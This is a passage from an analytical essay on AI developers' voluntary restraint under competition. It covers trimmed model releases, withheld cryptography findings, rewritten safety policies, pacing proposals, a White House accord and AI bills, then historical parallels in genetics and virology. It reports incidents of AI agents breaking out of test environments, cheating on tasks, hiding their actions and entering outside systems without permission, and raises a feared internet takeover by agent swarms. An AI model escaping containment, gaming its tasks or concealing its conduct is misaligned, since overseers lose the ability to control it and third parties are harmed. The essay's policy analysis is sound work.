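| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
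| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The precaution reduced the share of flaws that the model exploited from about nine in ten to four in five. It also moved Moonshot from first to second place among these open models. Moonshot held back even though DeepSeek was offering more hacking ability than Moonshot was willing to release.

That was probably a small sacrifice, because the model's scores remained competitive. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also reports that the model matched or came close to the strongest closed models on tests of coding, agent work and knowledge. Moonshot's comparison of the two versions covers hacking, not coding in general, so it is unclear whether the cuts reduced the model's coding skill.

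Moonshot may have had political as well as ethical reasons for holding its system back. A week earlier, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that automatically find software flaws, according to Reuters reporting in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). In July, the White House had also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. A reputation for recklessness would have hurt Moonshot with both governments.

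Moonshot's stated rule for its decision is looser than the decision suggests. The company did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it pointed out that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is relative to competitors, so the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises whenever a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking. In about three months, Moonshot's own open models went from exploiting a third of the flaws to exploiting four-fifths. The release is also irreversible, and people who download the weights can train the missing skills back in.

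### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to research findings rather than to a product. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the American government, had limited access to the findings, and would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

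The reason was that attackers could use the details before anyone had replaced the affected systems. Both companies said the public faced no immediate threat and urged a faster move to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. They planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The developers lost some scientific credit by keeping their methods secret, though the announcement brought plenty of attention. Secrecy also kept useful methods from other developers. Although a company that withholds a chatbot loses customers to companies that sell one, withholding a research method may strengthen its lead, so the competitive incentive here largely favored caution.

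The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, made to Anthropic, OpenAI and apparently Google, and says it is unclear whether all of them complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On December 8 the agency denied that it was slowing AI but did not say whether it had made the request, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

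Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both developers were defending their own work on the premise that restraint does not bind others. The premise has some support, since two teams reached the findings independently within months.

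### When restrictions last

The six cases differ in several ways that might explain their outcomes.

| Case | Developer's position | Danger | What it could still sell | Known government role | How long it lasted |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-2 | Ahead at first | Broad | Nothing | None | Nearly 9 months |
| LaMDA | Ahead or level until ChatGPT | Broad | Nothing based on the chatbot | None | About 2 years, then 16 weeks after ChatGPT |
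| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Broad | Nothing | None | 22 months by April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview and successors | Ahead | Specific | Full model to some customers, safer version to all | Temporary shutdown | 8 months so far |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Behind the best closed models | Specific | The whole trimmed model | Export rules proposed | Since October 2026 |
| Cryptography findings | Apparently ahead | Specific | Their models, but not the findings | Consultation and a reported request to pause | Public for only days |

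The restrictions that ended lasted longer than the ones still in place have so far. GPT-2's lasted longer than Anthropic's has, and LaMDA's lasted longer still. The recent restrictions may not have had time to fail. Cases in which one condition changed and most others stayed the same are more useful to compare than durations.

Google comes closest to a test of whether being ahead makes a developer more willing to hold a system back. Its technology was much the same before and after ChatGPT, but it gave up its restriction within four months of losing its lead with the public. Moonshot is a partial exception because it removed hacking skills while DeepSeek was ahead in them, though it gave up only a narrow ability. Anthropic has not yet faced a rival that sells equal hacking skills without limits.

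There is better evidence that a specific danger encourages restraint. In July 2026, Anthropic published its models' attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed, and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. It had first shared them with the government and industry. The weaknesses in December affected cryptography already in use, and the company kept the details secret. It had consulted officials both times, so consultation alone doesn't explain the difference.

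A developer can more easily keep selling a system if it restricts only a specific danger. Anthropic can block help with hacking while leaving the rest of Fable intact, and Moonshot could remove attack material without removing programming. The three restrictions on specific dangers were also the only three that left their developers with something to sell, so these cases can't show which condition matters more. Chalmers's proposal meets neither condition because it confines the whole system to guard against every kind of danger. In that respect it resembles the restrictions on GPT-2 and LaMDA, which ended, and the plan of a company that has not yet shown a product.

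American officials temporarily shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and reportedly tried to slow the cryptography research, but in the same year the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military use. A government, unlike a company, can bind every developer in its own country, but it needs an agreement to bind foreign developers. The experts who opposed the June directive complained about this limit.

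Six cases are far too few to separate these influences, and they are not a random sample. The public learned of them because the developer announced the restriction, journalists obtained internal accounts, or a later release revealed what had been held back. The table would miss a company that quietly shelved a dangerous model, or one that considered a delay and rejected it. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so some of the most effective restrictions may be unknown to customers and competitors. The cases also don't show what developers would have done without rivals. Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, and OpenAI might have published GPT-2 on the same day even if nobody had copied it.

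## Written commitments to restraint, and what competition did to them

Developers have also written down what they would do if a future model became dangerous. These documents are a good test of the objection from competition, because a developer that later wants to go faster must either break its promise or change the text, and outsiders can compare the versions.

The objection's fourth premise is that one developer's restraint does not bind the others. A developer that makes an unconditional promise, which holds whatever rivals do, accepts that they may overtake it. A conditional promise limits that risk because it holds only while rivals are careful enough, or only while the developer is ahead of them. It also gives rivals some reason to be careful, since their own recklessness would end it. An enforced limit, which comes from a law or treaty that somebody else can uphold, makes the premise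 false for every developer it covers.

### Promises with a way out

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, adapted from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter rules on security and release at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever it could build more powerful models before it could meet the rules for them. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

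In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

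The policy did affect what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company applied the third level's safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model before establishing that the model needed them. But these safeguards were affordable, and Anthropic did not have to stop training.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of its rivals. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied that it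 was giving in to the market. It also promised to be more open and to match its rivals' safety efforts. Fortune judged that the new policy left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules.

Kaplan used the fourth premise to justify withdrawing a promise, which makes this some of the most direct evidence for the objection. He said that a lone pause would be useless, not that it would be unprofitable. He may well have believed this, but a company that mainly wanted revenue would find the same argument convenient. In the same week, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, although refusing did it considerable harm. Those two limits were narrow and, unlike the promise it withdrew, could not have made it lose its place in the race.

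OpenAI had included a similar condition in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

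Google DeepMind's condition is broader than OpenAI's exception, which requires a rival to release something dangerous. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer uses them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It could therefore decline to adopt such safeguards simply because its rivals had not adopted them.

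Conditions like these can let the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose each of *n* developers will lower its safeguards to match any rival that goes lower. They all end up at the lowest level that any one of them chose. If each has an independent chance *p* of being reckless, the chance that this happens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 10 percent, that is 19 percent for two developers and 65 percent for ten. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would keep it from lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety efforts could raise standards, because if every developer made and kept that promise, they would all rise to the standard of the most careful. Developers are probably more willing to match a safeguard that takes little time or money, such as an extra test, than one that takes a lot, such as a year in a sealed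 simulation.

In July 2026 an outside review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A quiet retreat is worse than an announced one because governments and rivals can't respond to a change they haven't noticed. But a weaker commitment doesn't prove competitive pressure, since a developer may also drop a rule because the danger turned out to be smaller or because nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave this measurement problem as one of its reasons, but its case is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than most because Kaplan also named competitors.

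| Date | Commitment | What releases the developer |
|--|--|--|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic keeps the promise to pause | Also a rival that passes a danger threshold unprotected |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind adopts safeguards for dangerous abilities | Other developers not adopting similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI requires safeguards for high-risk systems | A rival's release without comparable safeguards |
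| February 2026 | Anthropic will delay if it leads and the risk is significant | Losing the lead, or judging the risk to be lower |

### The call to slow down

In June 2026, four months after the rewrite, Anthropic raised the idea of slowing or pausing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. He said he didn't even need to mention China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

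On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive again argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and Musk agreed. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the agents had broken out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and had hidden what they were doing. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives might be able to take over the entire internet.

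Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier proposals for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about these dangers from the extra time. Now they had systems worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. By the same reasoning, confining an AI for study is more useful when it can already do some of the things people fear.

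He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it would take whatever its rivals did.

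*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how rivals responded within hours. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction. These responses suggest that competitors can agree on the danger, but agreeing that everybody should slow down did not commit any of them to doing it first.

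ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) identified the obstacles at the time as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, planned share sales, and resistance from President Trump, whose administration did not want to lose the American lead over China. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. People who believe this see little point in an indefinite pause, but may still support slowing down enough to prepare.

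Competition from China limits how much time American developers can gain by slowing down. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wanted an extra year or two, so even using up the whole lead would provide at most about one year. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slowed Chinese developers. This is why he supports export controls on advanced chips.

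He also argued, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell how quickly a company's software is improving, so a treaty limiting AI would depend on access like that of the embedded evaluators.

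### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
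- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer was a response to recent failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. These failures embarrassed developers and invited regulation, which gave them a practical reason to improve containment.

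The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Its four layers concern monitoring and auditing, and none limits how fast a company may improve its models or when it may connect them to the internet. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

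Events on the same day gave reasons to doubt that self-policing would be enough. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Postponing the share sale spared OpenAI the demands of the stock market, but it still faced demands from private investors.

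A voluntary accord can still make restraint easier if it lets each developer see what the others are doing. Outside evaluators could expose the secret racing that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they could tell rivals or the government what they saw. An evaluator who reports only to the company's own board protects the company from its mistakes, but competitors still don't learn whether the company is racing.

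### Six weeks and fourteen days

Two months later, Anthropic went further on its own. On November 19, it had raised $81 billion in the largest public share sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced new voluntary limits and proposals for a law.

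Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company had not reached the higher standard of security and alignment (making an AI behave as people intend) that it now wanted before training. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

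Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" as close as this one (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. The model may come out less than six weeks late, though, because researchers can prepare better data and methods while they wait.

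This delay was very close to what Anthropic had promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February 2026. Anthropic held back training because its safeguards were not good enough, even though rivals were free to continue. Withdrawing the written promise had not ruled out pausing alone. But Anthropic was widely seen as leading the race in late 2026, so the delay also fits the weaker policy, under which only a leader slows down. It doesn't show what the company would do if it were behind.

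Under its second limit, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training. The delay gives staff time to study the model before using it to develop its successor. This is a small form of containment, since it limits what the AI can affect. It resembles the initial period of observation that Chalmers wanted, but it keeps the model from only one kind of work.

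Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is asking for a common rule with a wait four to six times as long as the one it has accepted alone. Given the fourth premise, we would expect this gap even from a developer that believes in the danger. The Straits Times took it as a sign of pressure from investors and the race. Amodei described the shorter wait as an experiment that Anthropic might extend, which is another plausible reason to start low.

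Even the longer wait would have a limited effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both periods in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. They found these delays to superintelligence:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
|--|--|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. They are still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for. Their figures depend on an uncertain forecast of how quickly AI will improve itself, and a slower takeoff could change them.

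A rough calculation with current figures also suggests that the shorter wait would sacrifice little progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose AI help exactly doubles the speed, and Anthropic went without it for 14 days. It would make 14 days' worth of unaided progress instead of 28, and could recover the difference in 7 days at the faster speed. The actual loss is smaller, because only the newest model has to wait. If AI comes to do more of the research, each day of waiting will sacrifice more progress, and the temptation to end the wait early will grow.

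The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 85 when the driver needed to stop. Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

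The announcement didn't obviously hurt Anthropic's share price, which was up about 8 percent in early trading that morning, at $98.85. The shares had fallen below their original price of $83 the week before. Many things affect a share price on any one morning, but AI stocks had fallen after the September calls for a wider slowdown, so investors may mind a short delay by one company much less than a slowdown across the industry.

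### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own proposal on November 30. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their restraint depends on developers reaching an agreement, whereas Anthropic had already begun its delay.

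A limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is simple, and developers already calculate it during training.

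Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. A model trained to act can become much better at running a company or attacking a network without becoming better at predicting the next word. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore speed up the shift from question-answering systems to agents.

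### Whether a good example spreads

Amodei thinks restraint can also spread without law, through a "race to the top" in which a responsible developer puts pressure on the others. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

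This directly challenges the fourth premise, and the example of the embedded evaluators gives the challenge some support. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else, Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, and the accord seventeen days later included outside evaluators. But offices and laptops for evaluators cost a large developer almost nothing, and an example spreads much less easily when following it means losing six weeks.

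Amodei concedes that a developer influences its rivals' safety practices more when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a bad trade if even the best current safety practices fall well short, since Amodei thinks a developer can still influence its rivals to some extent from behind. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes gives up money to do what it thinks is right, but says it doesn't always do so.

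### Agreements and laws

Developers who want to slow down together face a legal risk in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel limiting output. A public safety defense may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended by arguing that cheap work would be dangerous.

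The law gives developers more room to agree on how to test models than on how fast to develop them, because developers who share a test can still compete to build the best model that passes. This may explain why Amodei and Altman appeared to disagree. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A single developer can delay its own model or admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but it can't sign a private agreement with its rivals on how fast they will all develop AI without legal risk.

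A law could impose requirements that a private agreement can't. Amodei's November essay proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would block a developer from training or releasing a model above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. He wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted developers to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the law.

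The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and include a power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would do to restraint |
|--|--|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the government block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards for developers to follow |
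| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast abilities grow |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to enforcing a period of confinement, because a developer would have to keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it. But the rule covers release, and a company could do a lot with an unreleased model internally. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly limit the pace. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than any of these, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

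An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei addresses this partly through diplomacy, including a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, and partly through three bills meant to hold China back by controlling chips. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Under his proposals, American companies would no longer have to trust one another to show restraint, because the law would enforce it, but that restraint would still depend on the United States staying ahead of China.

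### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules because rules would protect their position. On the day of the September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. Karpf (2026), who comes from the opposite political side, voiced a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He wanted public regulation rather than industry self-regulation.

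Amodei gave these critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company has an interest in an agreement that slows everyone equally, because it keeps its lead. Mandatory audits can also protect leading companies if a startup has to pay as much for them as a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

The six-week delay is the best evidence against Sacks's argument, because Anthropic chose it voluntarily and gave its rivals time to catch up. A company that cared only about protecting its lead would have asked for the rule and kept training until the rule passed. But the delay is short, and a company might accept a small loss to make a favorable law more likely.

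The charge is also stronger against some rules than others. A waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, slows the leader and lets followers catch up. A fixed limit on ability would do the same, since the leader would reach it first. A common limit on the pace of development would preserve everyone's position, and an expensive license would keep newcomers out. Even a self-interested proposal can reduce the danger, but companies are poorly placed to choose the rules they would have to obey.

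## How restrictions fared in genetics, virology and driverless cars

Most of AI developers' promises are only a few years old, so it is too early to tell how well they will last. Scientists and engineers in other fields have also worked under safety restrictions while competing with rivals, and in some cases the results are now known.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a class about a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at the class, worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, and phoned Berg to argue against the experiment. Berg and Mertz dropped it. By 1974 splicing genes had become much easier, and a committee led by Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments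 until somebody had assessed the dangers.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume the work safely. On the day the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of American biomedical research, adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required something like a military germ-warfare laboratory. They also restricted which vectors, the loops of DNA that carry a new gene into a bacterium, scientists could use.

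In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, the physician Cook-Deegan wrote that he knew of no violation during the voluntary phase. Companies also stopped their research. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly wrote in 1983 that the firm had halted its work until after the Asilomar conference.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research succeeded without a law, but scientists gave up less than it might seem. The economist Stern (1995) notes in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that methods for reading and synthesizing DNA improved considerably during the moratorium, so researchers could still make progress. Nobody was close to a product either, since Genentech, the first company devoted to recombinant DNA, started only shortly before the guidelines came out.

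### The race for insulin

Once work resumed, several groups tried to make bacteria produce human insulin, so that people with diabetes would no longer have to rely on insulin from cattle and pigs. One leading group broke the rules, another followed them, which put it at a considerable disadvantage, and a third used a method the rules did not cover.

The group that broke the rules worked at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), under William Rutter and Howard Goodman. In January 1977 a young researcher there, Axel Ullrich, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a vector called pBR322. The NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved the vector, but the guidelines also required the agency's director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. Ullrich had heard about the approval by phone and said he did not know the difference between approval and certification. A colleague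 made the same mistake with another gene. Cook-Deegan points out that the committee met only four times a year, while the scientists were competing hour by hour.

The researchers learned on February 4 that the vector still lacked certification. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19, and in May the laboratory announced that it had cloned the gene, without mentioning the breach. The journal *Science* exposed it in September.

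In 1995 a federal trial court ruled in a patent dispute between the university and Lilly that an honest mistake had turned into a deliberate violation. It found that the researchers had kept using results from the forbidden experiments and published them as work done with a certified vector, both for commercial reasons. Goodman had contacted Lilly and Genentech within two weeks of learning that the cloning had worked. His notes of a call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved." When Cook-Deegan wrote his paper, the university had appealed and some of the facts were still in dispute. If the court was right, this is good evidence that developers will break a safety rule for commercial gain. But the researchers had reason to think the vector was safe. Tests soon confirmed that it was, and the NIH certified it in July 1977. The case therefore doesn't show that they would have taken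 a risk they believed was serious.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard followed the rules on recombinant DNA. Harvard had a P3 containment laboratory by November 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978), but work with natural human genes required the stricter P4 level. The group therefore arranged to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research center. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying to England with "essentially a laboratory in a kit".

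The Harvard team's source material became contaminated during preparations for the trip. They noticed only after doing much of the work, and they didn't have time to start again. Ullrich, whose laboratory now had a contract with Lilly, went to one of the company's facilities in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. His materials became contaminated on the way. Complying with the rules therefore delayed both groups and probably contributed to their failures, since neither would otherwise have had to move its experiments overseas. But it may not have decided the race. Stern thinks that Harvard could at best have finished at about the same time as Genentech, and that Ullrich would have finished later.

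Genentech's scientists avoided the problem by building the human insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so the scientists could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco with minimal precautions. They succeeded on August 24, 1978, and Genentech soon signed an agreement with Lilly. By 1995 the resulting drug accounted for more than 60 percent of American insulin sales.

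Genentech may not have chosen synthetic DNA to escape the rules. Stern explains that the university scientists preferred natural DNA because they wanted to learn how genes work, whereas the company only needed a product. The lighter rules for synthetic DNA may also have been reasonable, since a synthetic gene contains only the sequence that chemists put into it. But the strictest rules slowed Genentech's rivals and not Genentech. Limits on AI could have a similar effect if they covered one way of making a system more capable but not another.

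### Why the rules mostly held

Cook-Deegan knew of only two real violations of the guidelines, the one at UCSF and a later one by Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval and after telling both patients that he would not use it. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach a report on his misconduct to certain grant applications.

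The NIH could punish Cline for experiments abroad because its rules applied to any molecules made with its money. A funder's rules can therefore sometimes apply abroad where a national law would not. Even a suspected breach could delay funding. The NIH held up Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months when an agreement covering his work at Harvard turned out to be missing from its files, although investigators eventually cleared him. But the NIH did not always punish, and it took no further action over UCSF.

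Breaches were also hard to hide in such a small field. Rumors about UCSF reached the university's safety committee through a laboratory technician, and rumors about Cline spread among blood specialists before a newspaper confirmed them. Scientists shared a reason to comply, because Congress was considering stricter controls and a scandal might have led to a law. This may be why privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines too, even though the NIH could not take away their funding.

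Governments around the world also relaxed their restrictions after tests and practical experience suggested that the danger was much smaller than scientists had feared, as Johnson describes. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken heavier or less flexible rules more often. In his racing metaphor, it is one thing to ask drivers to hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, but "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine". By this reasoning, developers are more likely to accept Chalmers's temporary confinement than Yampolskiy's permanent confinement.

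### The influenza pause

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread among ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. That December, the American government asked two journals to leave out details that could help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

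On January 20, 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Thirty-nine people signed the announcement, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). The University of Wisconsin–Madison reproduced it in *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

Few scientists worked on lab-bred bird flu, so one letter pausing the research could cover much of the field. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, expected most of them to join. TheBlaze's *Scientists Put Controversial Research With Deadly Lab-Bred Bird Flu on Hold* (2012) quotes him: "There aren't a lot of people who are doing that". The two leading teams had also finished their most famous experiments and were about to publish them, so they had less to lose by pausing than a team just behind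 them would have had.

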